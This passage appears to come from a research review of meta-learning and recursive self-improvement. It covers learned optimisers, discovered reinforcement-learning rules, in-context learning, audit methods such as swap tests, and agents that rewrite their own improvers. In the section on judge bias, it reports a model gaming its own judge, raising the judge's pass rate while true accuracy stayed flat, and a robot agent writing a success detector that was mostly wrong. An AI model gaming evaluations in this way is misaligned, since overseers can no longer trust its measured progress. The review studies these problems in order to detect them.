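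Celo2 generalises better partly because its network has less to learn. VeLO's network controls both the direction and the size of each update and effectively sets the schedule. In Celo2, the network produces an update, a fixed formula rescales it, and the user chooses the step size and schedule. In a test on a small language model, letting the network also control the size of its updates raised the loss from 3.81 to 3.90.

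Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser from 2024. This step makes the different directions in a proposed change to a grid of weights about equally strong, so that the largest ones don't dominate. Moudgil and colleagues tested a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in how it computed the change before this step. It used a learned rule, while Muon uses a simple running average of slopes. On a language model with 124 million weights, the two reached almost the same final loss, 3.3559 with Celo2 and 3.3564 with Muon.

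The version of Celo2 that Huang and colleagues trained for longer runs beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion. On a standard image test, one type of network reached 76.4% accuracy with the learned optimiser and 74.0% with AdamW. For a second type, the gap was 0.3 points.

The learned optimiser began by imitating Muon, a hand-designed optimiser, and then improved on it, at least for smaller models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best hand-designed optimisers still generalise better across model sizes. They trained theirs on only four tiny image tasks and lacked the computation for larger ones, so training on more varied tasks might close the gap.

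### Discovering rules for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent needs an update rule, which turns its actions and rewards into changes to its network. DQN, a well-known hand-designed rule, trains the network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. It compares each prediction with the reward received plus the reward the network predicts from the next situation onward, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. People developed ideas like these over decades.

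*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, from 2020, described a method that learns the whole rule, including what the agent should predict. Its rule came from simple environments such as grid worlds and then worked to some extent on Atari video games. The same line of research led to DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in the journal Nature. On its project page, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, explain how the search worked:

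1. A neural network called the meta-network serves as the update rule. It starts with random weights.
2. Many agents play in different environments. Each agent chooses actions and also makes predictions that have no preset meaning.
3. The meta-network reads each agent's rewards and predictions and determines how the agent's network should change.
4. The system measures how well the agents do after these changes and adjusts the meta-network by gradient descent so that later agents learn better.

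The search therefore covered every rule this meta-network could represent. People still chose the meta-network's form, the environments and the rewards, so the search could not find a completely different approach to learning from rewards.

Oh and colleagues found their first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They tested it on two other collections of games, then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103. They also tested both rules on three games neither had trained on: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing rules on several benchmarks and worked well in unfamiliar environments. It improved with the number, variety and difficulty of the training environments, and with total experience. Baxter's theory also requires many tasks at level 2, though the effects of variety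 and total experience are hard to separate in these results.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined Disco103 on small games designed to isolate particular skills. The rule has a memory that builds up as an agent trains. In a game called Catch, an agent with this memory learned well whether rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than normal. When Luo erased the memory after every update, the agent no longer learned well from the smaller rewards.

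Disco103 had mixed results against DQN, scoring 0.94 to DQN's 0.77 in one game without breaks and 0.73 to 0.96 in another. Disco103 also seemed to recover much faster when Luo reversed the controls in Catch. But DQN had been learning from a larger store of past play, most of which the reversal had made misleading. When both had stores of the same size, DQN recovered slightly better, so Disco103's apparent advantage had come from the stored data rather than its learned rule.

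In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to remove the need for human-designed training games by using random neural networks to generate them. The networks determined how each situation followed from the last and what reward the player received. Gaspard chose 16 games in which learning clearly helped and used DiscoRL's method to find a new rule. On four similar games that were not used to find the rule, agents trained with it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN.

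The next table shows average scores on six human-designed tasks, where higher is better. "Untrained" is Gaspard's rule before any meta-learning.

| Task | Untrained | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
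| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Meta-learning on random games improved results on all six tasks, but never enough to match DQN. Gaspard could not tell whether the rule needed more varied games or more training, since Disco57 had about 150 times as much experience. Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks, although the agents in this comparison were smaller and trained for much less time than those in Disco103's original tests.

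Other researchers use language models to search for rules in the form of readable code. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that started from GRPO, a hand-designed rule for training language models, and tested 64 alternatives. Some gave substantial gains on mathematics benchmarks. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) also uses language models to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms. It is hard to say which approach works best because researchers have rarely compared them, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025).

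### Learning from examples in a prompt

An optimiser or update rule does one kind of job, whereas large language models can learn a much wider range of tasks from the text in their prompt. This ability is called in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "cat → TAC, dog → GOD, sun →", a capable model continues with "NUS". It works out from the two examples that the task is to reverse and capitalise the letters, without any change to its weights.

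In-context learning fits the two-loop definition of meta-learning. The outer loop is the model's original training, which sets its weights (ω in the earlier notation). The inner loop runs each time the model reads a prompt, and the model holds what it learns in the network's temporary internal signals (θ).

Ordinary language-model training provides this outer loop without developers having to set it up. Models train by predicting the next word in text, and many documents contain patterns that can be learned only from the document itself, such as the layout of a table or the habits of a fictional character. A network that picks up these patterns early predicts the rest of the document better. Each such document is therefore a small learning task, and the training data contain an enormous number of them.

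Brown, Mann and colleagues described this process as meta-learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. GPT-3 answered about 34% of three-digit addition problems correctly without examples, and about 80% with several dozen solved problems in the prompt. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones.

Later models can learn from much longer prompts. In 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. It could also learn an unfamiliar data format or a new classification scheme from a prompt. No learned optimiser or discovered update rule is nearly this broad, so in-context learning is the best evidence that meta-learning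 can produce broad ability.

### Learning a task or recognising one

Examples in a prompt might help a model by pointing it to a task it has already learned. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) by giving language models examples with random answers, so that a glowing film review might be labelled negative. Accuracy hardly fell on many classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples apparently indicated the kind of question and the form of the answer, while the knowledge needed to answer came from earlier training.

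Recognition can't be the whole explanation. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labelled negative and every negative one positive. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, but the largest ones followed the reversed labels, which they could have learned only from the prompt.

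Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of behaviour, recognising familiar tasks and learning new ones, in small networks of the type used for language models. The networks had to infer a linear formula from noisy examples. Networks trained on only a few formulas treated every new problem as if one of those formulas must be the answer. With enough different formulas in training, they could work out new linear formulas about as well as a standard statistical method.

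### How much of the gain comes from scale and data

Another explanation for the abilities of language models is that larger networks trained on more data store more knowledge. A model trained on a lot of chemistry text will answer chemistry questions well even if it learns nothing from the prompt. That would be a gain at levels 0 and 1.

One way to separate learning from examples from stored knowledge is to measure how much the examples raise a model's score. On a trivia test, GPT-3 scored 64% without examples and 71% with them, so most of its score came from stored knowledge. On three-digit addition, the examples more than doubled its score. This comparison is imperfect because examples can also help a model recognise a task, as Min and colleagues found.

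Scale and data may also explain why models learn better from prompts. More text contains more patterns to practise on, and a larger network can represent better ways of learning them. If so, both explanations are correct, because more scale and data improve models partly by improving their in-context learning.

But this account offers little support for bootstrapping. GPT-3's outer loop used next-word prediction and a hand-designed optimiser, and in-context learning improved neither. People obtained better learners mainly by running a similar outer loop with more data and computation. In-context learning is therefore strong evidence for level 2 but not for level 3. A model also loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it, so gains from one task do not automatically help with the next.

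### What developers use in practice

Learned algorithms have seldom replaced hand-designed ones in training. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hand-designed optimisers remain the dominant choice, and Moudgil and colleagues wrote that learned ones have seen limited use. *Celo*, the predecessor of Celo2, said that such optimisers needed more work before they were ready for production. According to Luo, reinforcement learning for language models uses PPO and GRPO, which are both hand-designed. None of the studies of learned optimisers or discovered rules reports using one to train a leading language model, though there could be exceptions because companies keep many of their training methods secret.

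Unlike most learned learning algorithms, in-context learning is in everyday use. People use it whenever they give a trained language model instructions or examples for an unfamiliar task. It often replaces a separate round of training on that task, but the weights that make it possible come from hand-designed training.

Part of the difference is that a user who gets a bad answer from a prompt can try again in seconds, whereas an optimiser that diverges late in a large training run can waste weeks of computation. A learned optimiser also has to beat the best hand-designed one, which keeps improving. VeLO was compared mainly with versions of Adam, but Celo2 also had to compete with Muon.

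Level 2 has been dependable when the learner practised on many varied tasks and the new tasks were similar in kind, size and length. VeLO did well under these conditions, as did Gaspard's rule on new random games. Celo2 extended the range of tasks by letting the user set the step size, which often has to change from task to task. Learned algorithms often still work on less familiar tasks, but their failures are hard to predict. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO worked well on 90–95% of the tasks they tried, but on others its results varied greatly or it diverged. A possible safeguard they suggest is to switch to Adam when the learned optimiser becomes unstable. This limits the damage, but it requires a hand-designed algorithm that already works on the new task.

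## How to tell a better improver from a better product

VeLO trained many small networks faster than Adam but could not train a copy of itself, so good results on ordinary tasks are weak evidence that a system can produce better systems.

Most experiments on self-improving AI measure only the product. Its score can keep rising while the improver stays the same, as with Samuel's checkers program. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents built on language models. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote a package of skills for simulated agents. The model's weights, prompts and tools never changed, so the paper claims only that the package improved.

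### Five claims and the evidence they need

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) separate five claims that researchers make about such systems. They also distinguish the development score, which determines which changes a system keeps, from an audit, which measures the result on tasks that had no influence on those choices.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence needed |
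|---|---|---|
| Better product | the final system beats the initial one | an audit of both, with equal resources and a grader that doesn't share the development judge's errors |
| Accumulation | performance rises from round to round | audits of intermediate versions on a fixed set of tasks |
| Repeatability | the process works again when restarted | audits of at least two complete, independent runs |
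| Better improver | a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | a swap test |
| Compounding | the gains from better improvers themselves grow | repeated swap tests, with the total cost |

A system can meet the requirements in the top three rows even if its improver is fixed, and an improver can get better during a run whose gains have stalled. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't automatically support another. Testing one finished system ten times measures how noisy the tests are, but doesn't show whether a second run would succeed.

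ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart traces, shows why intermediate audits are useful. Over three rounds, its error rate fell from 39.6% to 21.3% on the data that guided its changes. Chen and colleagues report that the same rounds added 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on seven outside benchmarks, so the gain ratio q was 0.23 and then 0.13. Auditing only the final version would have shown a large improvement but not how quickly the gains shrank.

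### A loop in which nothing helps

Suppose a system tries 99 changes to itself, none of which makes it better or worse. Its test scores still vary by luck, and it keeps a change whenever the new score is the highest so far. The first change has a one-in-two chance of beating the original. The second has to be the highest of three scores, so its chance is one in three, and the last has a chance of one in a hundred. The expected number of accepted changes is:

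1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Chen and colleagues call this a null loop. Given 1,000 proposals, it would accept about 6.5 on average. If luck changes scores with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 100 scores is on average about five points above the true value, so the system appears to have gained about five points. An unbiased audit would find an average gain of zero.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real experiment that also used 99 proposals. In its system, AIDE², one AI research agent rewrites the code of another. The main run accepted seven changes, and two more complete runs accepted two and four. The average is 4.3, almost the same as in the null loop. Even seven is unremarkable, because the null loop's count has a standard deviation of about 1.9.

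The evidence that any of the changes helped thus comes from the audits, not from the number of changes accepted. The final agent beat the starting agent on four outside benchmarks that weren't used to choose changes, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. Those results are evidence that the main run produced a better product, but they can't show that it produced a better improver, because the agent proposing the changes stayed the same throughout.

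Researchers can measure the effect of luck by running the same loop with shuffled feedback. They can also retest a promising change before accepting it. In a study of a system called Athanor, the best candidates scored higher on their first test than their average on later tests in 19 of 23 cases, as you would expect if luck had helped to select them.

The 4.2 figure is a benchmark for one simple case, not a limit. It assumes that luck affects each proposal separately. If luck in the test questions shifted every score by the same amount, no useless change would beat the original.

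### When the judge and the auditor share a bias

An audit on new tasks can still report a false gain if the auditor shares a bias with the judge used during development. Suppose that judge is a language model that grades another model's essays and gives too much credit for a confident tone. Over many rounds the essays become more confident but no better, and the judge overrates the final ones by 10 points more than the first ones. An auditor with the same bias at 60% of the strength would report a gain of 6 points on essay questions that neither model has seen.

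In general, if λ is the share of the judge's bias that the auditor also has:

average audited gain = true gain + λ × increase in the judge's overrating

Using a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee that λ is zero. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model practised against its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were exactly correct, as measured by a hidden check, stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as running a program to see whether it works. Such checks are much harder to find for essays than for code.

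Improvement may be harder to measure when a system can change how its own success is judged. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot agent that wrote and saved a program for detecting success. The program passed 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the program. Scores from before and after a change in the judging method are not on the same scale, so researchers need a fixed outside reference to compare them.

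### When system and improver change together

Even a perfect audit can leave the cause of a gain unknown. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two states of a system, A and B, both score zero. They could be two programs that fail every test, A because its whole approach is wrong and B because of a typo. Any improver raises the score by an average of 0.1 when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B.

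In a run that passes through both states, the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B. The two improvers are equally good, but the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8, which makes the later one look eight times as effective. The table compares this case with one in which the later improver is better. Only the rows marked "observed" occur in the run.

| Combination | Gain if only the state matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
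|---|---|---|
| earlier improver, state A (observed) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| earlier improver, state B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| later improver, state A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| later improver, state B (observed) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A better improver and a better product both predict the same run. Chen and colleagues prove that if each state always occurs with the same improver, no number of runs can tell the two explanations apart without further assumptions. If random changes sometimes pair the same state with different improvers, ordinary runs can provide some of the comparisons needed to tell them apart.

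An improver can also get better while the system's gains shrink, because the system may be approaching its ceiling. ECG-RSI's early rounds may have fixed the easiest errors, so its falling gain ratio is not evidence that its improver became worse. The ratio still measures how fast that run was slowing down.

### The swap test

A swap test fills in the missing rows of the table. Researchers give identical copies of one starting system to the earlier and later improvers, allow both the same budget, and audit the results. If both improvers produce a gain of 0.1 when starting from A, the improver's apparent progress came from the change in starting state.

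The starting systems must be identical except for the improver. Matching their scores is not enough, because A and B both scored zero. The later improver also must not include parts of the product it helped build. The transfer experiment in Hyperagents failed this condition because the task-performing agent moved with the improver.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, recommend repeating the test with several starting systems, since an improver may work well only with the system it developed alongside. They measure each improver's gain as the system's score after the improver's work minus its score before. A useful improver needs a positive gain as well as an advantage over its predecessor. Suppose a system starts at 40. If the earlier improver brings it to 46 and the later one to 49, both help, and the later improver has a three-point advantage.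 If they bring it to 35 and 38 instead, the later improver has the same advantage, but both have made the system worse.

The researchers also have to decide who chooses the data. Han and colleagues propose one version in which both improvers receive the same data, to compare how well they use it. In another, each collects its own data within the same limits, so an improver can benefit from choosing better experiments.

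Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test, which they call an "ignition test", on AIDE². They started six new 50-step runs from the best agent found in the first 50 steps. In three runs, a copy of that agent proposed the changes. In the other three, the human-engineered agent that had driven the original run proposed them. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent proposing changes and 0.782 with the human-engineered one.

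The discovered agent reached its final range after about 20 steps and the other agent after about 40, but the researchers considered three runs of each too few to show a difference. They thought a conclusive test would cost too much. For instance, if final scores had a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, it would take about 63 runs per improver to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.005.

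### Evolving and frozen improvers

Many studies instead compare two complete runs, one in which the improver can change and one in which it stays frozen. This measures the total benefit of letting the improver change, which may be what someone building such a system most wants to know. But after the first few rounds, the two runs usually contain different systems.

In the example with A and B, suppose the evolving run reaches B early and the frozen run stays at A. The evolving run then gains 0.8 per round and the frozen run gains 0.1. Letting the improver change helped because it led to a state that was easier to improve. But the original improver would also have gained 0.8 from B, so the final improver is no better than the first. Only a swap test from a shared starting point would show this.

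### Compounding and level 3

To test for compounding, researchers could give each improver in a series a copy of the same starting system. Suppose four successive versions add 5, 6, 8 and 11 points. Each version's advantage over the one before grows, from 1 point to 2 and then 3. If the versions instead added 5, 8, 9.5 and 10.25 points, each would still be better than its predecessor, but the advantage would halve each time. If that continued, no later version would add more than 11 points. The starting system also needs plenty of room to improve, because even different improvers look alike once they all reach its ceiling.

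A swap test can also extend to level 3. A meta-improver revises improvers, so researchers can't judge it by the final product of a single run. They would need to follow its effects down through the levels:

1. Give the earlier and later meta-improvers identical copies of one improver, with the same records of past work and the same budget.
2. Let each meta-improver revise its copy.
3. Give the two revised improvers identical copies of a new starting system, again with equal budgets.
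4. Audit the two products.

Level 3 has improved if the later meta-improver's branch reliably yields a better product. It isn't enough to show that a revised improver beats the original, because a meta-improver that never changed could have made that revision.

With two meta-improvers, ten revisions from each, and ten products from each revised improver, this test would require researchers to build and audit 200 products. Making 100 products from a single revision wouldn't replace the other nine revisions, because those products would reveal little about the others.

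Luo and colleagues designed a test for robots whose improver also revises itself. Suppose a robot keeps missing its grasp, and its improver changes how it trains while keeping a memory of which past repairs worked. First, this memory must lead to better training on new kinds of failure than the improver could provide without it. The improver then revises itself twice from the same starting point, once with the memory and once without it. The version revised with the memory must beat both the unrevised improver and the version revised without the memory. The first comparison tests whether the revision helped, and the second tests whether the lessons from earlier repairs contributed.

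Luo and colleagues estimate that one round of this test requires training four robot controllers, with about 1,200 practice attempts in total, before evaluation and repeats. The test works when the improver keeps what it has learned in a separate memory or piece of code. If the lessons are in a neural network's weights, removing them also changes the improver that makes the revision, so researchers would need another method. Luo and colleagues found no study with physical robots that had isolated a gain due to recursion.

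### What published studies test

To find out how often researchers provide the right evidence, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers up to 17 October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of 173 papers, 114 described a system that had run an improvement loop and reported an experiment to evaluate it. In 90 of these, the researchers called their own loop or system recursive self-improvement.

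| Evidence | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| product tested on tasks unused for selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| comparison with another method at an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| audits of at least two complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| audits across rounds, among studies claiming accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| same-start improver comparison at an equal budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

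Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the proposed method. Only four of the 23 met the strict standard, including MetaRSI, whose later improver did better, and STOP, whose results were mixed. Of the other 19, seven compared evolving and frozen improvers, nine used other designs, and three started from the same system but did not clearly match the budgets. AIDE² is not among the 26 because it reported an inconclusive test and did not claim a better improver.

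The census also has weaknesses. A language-model assistant first read every paper and proposed classifications. A person independently classified a random sample of 30 papers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. The assistant's classifications matched the settled ones only 81% of the time. Most classifications outside this sample were not individually checked by people, although another coder separately examined the improver comparisons.

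The errors probably make the field look better than it is. Of the 29 sampled papers that remained eligible, 41% tested the product on tasks not used for selection, compared with 64% of the other 85. Only 14% audited repeated runs, compared with 25% of the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The finding about improvers also comes from a small group, and the 95% interval around the 15% figure runs from 6% to 34%.

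Selecting papers by their label leaves out research on similar systems under other names, so Chen and colleagues also examined 20 well-known works on self-improvement, 18 of which were outside the search. Eight claimed a better improver, but only STOP had compared improvers from the same starting point with equal budgets. These 20 works were not a random sample either. The census also counts only the tests that papers report, so some untested improvers may have become better.

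## What happened when language-model agents rewrote their own improvement procedure

Since 2023, several research groups have built systems in which a language model improves an agent and also rewrites the procedure for improving it. Most of these systems change the agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model, and leave the model's weights alone. A harness is text, so a model that can write programs can edit one.

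In these systems, changing the harness is level 2, changing the improver is level 3, and changing whatever revises the improver is level 4. Liu and colleagues add that a revised improver contributes to recursive self-improvement only if the system keeps it and uses it to build later versions.

### Two systems that edited their own code

STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023) was an early test. Its improver is a program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, then uses a language model to write a better version. The researchers also had the improver work on its own code. A rewritten improver counts as better only if it improves other programs more. The language model's weights stay fixed.

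According to *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design that reviews such systems, average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. The loop therefore helped only a model that was already good at the work, which counts against the idea that any modest learner could improve itself this way. Each rewrite of the improver affects all later ones, so a weak model's errors may compound as a strong model's gains do.

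The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applied self-editing to a complete coding agent. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it tests changes instead of proving that they are useful. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, lets that agent rewrite its own code, tests the result on programming tasks and adds it to the archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80 rounds raised its score on a coding benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the benchmark's tasks were not used in those rounds.

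The loop works for this machine because its task and the editing of agents are both programming. Zhang and colleagues point out that most tasks don't overlap with editing agents. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at rewriting its own code. The machine also can't change one important part, a hand-written step that analyzes the test results and determines what the agent should improve next.

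### Editable and fixed improvers

Zhang and colleagues removed that fixed step. Their "hyperagent" is a single program that contains a task agent and an improver, and the improver can edit any of the code, including its own. The improver cannot change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing which archived agent to develop next.

The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In the first, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the second, it had to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but the final test was to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores from five runs of each version.

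| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| editable improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| editable improver, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The editable improver did significantly better than the fixed one on both tasks, but the size of the gap is misleading. The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were not in the required format, and correcting the format takes no skill at judging papers. One later agent accepted 94% of the papers, and 52% of its decisions were correct. An agent could therefore go from 0.0 to about 0.5 just by using the right format and giving nearly the same answer every time.

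The format problem may have affected the robot scores too. Agents first had to pass a short check on both tasks, and those that failed on either one scored zero on all the remaining training tasks.

The fixed improver was a weak baseline because it usually failed to correct the format within 100 rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine was a stronger baseline once the researchers had adapted its fixed step to each task by hand. The hyperagents, whose editable improver saved people this work, had higher median scores than the adapted version, but neither difference was statistically significant.

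Without the archive, the editable improver did no better than the fixed one. Lu and colleagues' evolving population also needed several surviving parents before selection could favour better improvers. But in the version without an archive, each new agent replaced its parent even if it was worse, so the low scores could come from keeping bad changes as well as from losing variety.

### Moving the improver to a new subject

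During these runs, the improvers added some general-purpose tools to their own code. One recorded every generation's score and compared recent averages with earlier ones. Another stored written conclusions in a memory. In one entry, the improver wrote that generation 55 had judged papers most accurately but too harshly, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths.

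To test whether such changes help elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues took improvers from the earlier runs and gave each 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The improvers could no longer change themselves. The main experiment transferred the task agent along with the improver, so its results combine the effects of both. A further test in the November 2026 version of the paper transfers each one separately.

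| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.0 |
| task agent only | 0.100 |
| improver only | 0.620 |
| both | 0.630 |

Comparing "improver only" with "neither" is effectively a swap test, because both start with the same task agent and run for the same number of rounds. The comparison is good evidence that the earlier runs produced a better improver and that the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar subject. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the same task, even when the researchers moved both the task agent and the improver.

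The size of the gain is again hard to interpret. The starting grader scored 0.0 because of its output format, so some of the 0.620 came from fixing the format. The test also covers only one new subject, with five runs.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the gains compound by letting the improvers edit themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. Hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave a large advantage after 50 rounds, but new hyperagents that edited themselves had almost caught up by round 200.

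The experienced improvers had already reached 0.630 in the 50-round test, which did not let them change themselves. Allowing self-editing and running four times as many rounds raised the median by only 0.010. Some room for improvement remained, because a run that started from a hand-built grader raised its score from 0.670 to 0.700. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

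### MetaRSI and its shrinking gains

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI, which has more levels and measures gains over several rounds. Level 2 has three improvers. One turns the system's past attempts into training data, another edits the harness, and the third trains the model's weights. At level 3, a scheduler decides when to use each improver and can rewrite its instructions. A meta-agent at level 4 revises the scheduler after every round. Nothing revises the meta-agent, and no part of the system can change the final scoring.

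In the main experiments, one language model with 35 billion weights filled every role, so the gains could not have come from a stronger model. In the first round, the average score on four coding, science and mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points, from 40.0 to 50.9. Using the same three improvers in a fixed order raised it by only 7.3 points.

The second round included a swap test of the improver, which here includes the scheduler. Two copies of the improved system had the same budget, but one used the original improver and the other used the meta-agent's revised version. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. Both runs then continued to round 5, with further revisions only in the second run.

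By round 5, the gain per round had fallen to 0.7 points without the revisions and 1.4 with them. Three steps separate rounds 2 and 5, so if the gain shrinks by the same factor each time:

- without revisions: 4.9 × q³ = 0.7, so q ≈ 0.52
- with revisions: 7.2 × q³ = 1.4, so q ≈ 0.58

These averages fit the rounds in between quite well. A constant ratio of 0.58 implies a total gain of 15.2 points over rounds 2 to 5, and the measured total was about 15.3. The last row of the table is a projection in which the gains keep shrinking at the same rate.

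| | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| gain in round 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| gain in round 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| average gain ratio q | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| total gain after five rounds | 20.7 | 26.2 |
| eventual total gain | 21.5 | 28.1 |

The higher level therefore raised the plateau by six or seven points. Tan and colleagues consider a run to have plateaued when a round adds 1.5 points or less, which happened in round 4 without the revisions and round 5 with them. About 70% of the extra gain came from the larger step in round 2, and the rest came from gains shrinking more slowly afterwards. For gains to compound, the revisions would have had to raise q to at least 1, but even with a revision after every round, each gain was only a little over half the one before.

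The improvers start from the same point only in round 2, so the later gains also depend on how much each had left to improve. MetaRSI records the meta-agent's work under a separate budget, and a full test of compounding would have to include that work.

Tan and colleagues also ran the loop on six leading models, using only the improvers for data and the harness. The average gain on a benchmark of command-line tasks fell from 7.3 points in the first round to 2.8 and then 1.2, giving gain ratios of about 0.38 and 0.43. The average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3, so the models had less room left to improve on this test. Models with lower starting scores had second-round gains that were larger relative to their first-round gains.

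Tan and colleagues describe these results as compounding because each round built on the last, but the gains did not grow. They explain the decline by saying that "an amplifier is not a source": the loop can bring out abilities a model already has, or make them more reliable, but it can't create knowledge that neither the model nor its test results contain. On this view, keeping q high would require a continuing supply of information from outside sources such as documents, experiments or people.

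### Skills for improving skills

Another way to make an improver editable is to write its procedure as instructions. In *Skill^∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when they seem useful. A meta-skill is a skill for improving other skills. An agent following it studies past failures, writes one or two new versions of a skill, tests them, sends them to an independent reviewer and chooses which to develop. The agent also follows these steps to improve the meta-skill itself. A meta-skill's score is the average gain of the skills it produces, and the agent can't change the scoring method.

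On 83 tasks, agents with no skills passed 45.5% of trials. Agents using skills made with the original meta-skill passed 55.9%, and agents using skills made with the improved meta-skill passed 60.7%. The original meta-skill therefore added 10.4 percentage points, and improving it added another 4.8. The language model, the starting skills and the limit of four new versions per skill were the same for both meta-skills, so comparing them was close to a swap test.

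The second gain varied by subject. The pass rate rose by 24 points in mathematics, which had only five tasks, and by 22 in media production. It fell by about three points in both cybersecurity and natural science and by five in industrial tasks. Tao and colleagues attribute the overall gain to a stricter rule about evidence. The improved meta-skill required a trial in which the agent made progress on the problem, whereas the original could accept a fix because the new instructions mentioned it.

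Improving the meta-skill used about as much computation as improving eleven ordinary skills. Spread over all 83 tasks, that added 13% to each task's computation. The published comparison covers only the first and last versions of the meta-skill, so we can't tell from it whether successive improvements grew or shrank.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) describes a related system that develops several lines of skills, each with its own meta-skill. It separates a skill's current score from its line's "meta-productivity", the rate at which the line produces stronger descendants. A skill with a high score may belong to a line whose improver can add little more. The paper hypothesizes that systems with a fixed improver stall when their repeated failures need a kind of diagnosis that the improver can't learn.

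MetaRSI's results partly fit this hypothesis, because revising the improver delayed the plateau by a round. But the gains still faded, so a fixed improver can't be the only cause. MetaSkill-Evolve is also partly fixed. According to Tao and colleagues, the roles of its five agents and the connections between them never change.

### Adding layers under a fixed rule

Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang's Meta^n (2026) stacks layers above a problem-solving program without changing the operation that builds them. According to Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), the operation makes each new layer by reading the code below that layer and the records of that code's attempts. It then writes advice on how to approach the tasks and a library of reusable functions. Because the operation has more to read each time, later layers can respond to problems that earlier ones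 left unsolved.

Meta^n outperformed earlier self-improving agents on eight families of benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test designed to be hard to solve with memorised skills, Meta^n scored above zero, while two rival systems scored zero. Its layers took on different jobs without being told to. Some set strategy, for example, while others collected algorithms or directed tasks to suitable methods. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that most of the benefit of stacking layers came from the information each layer passed to the next.

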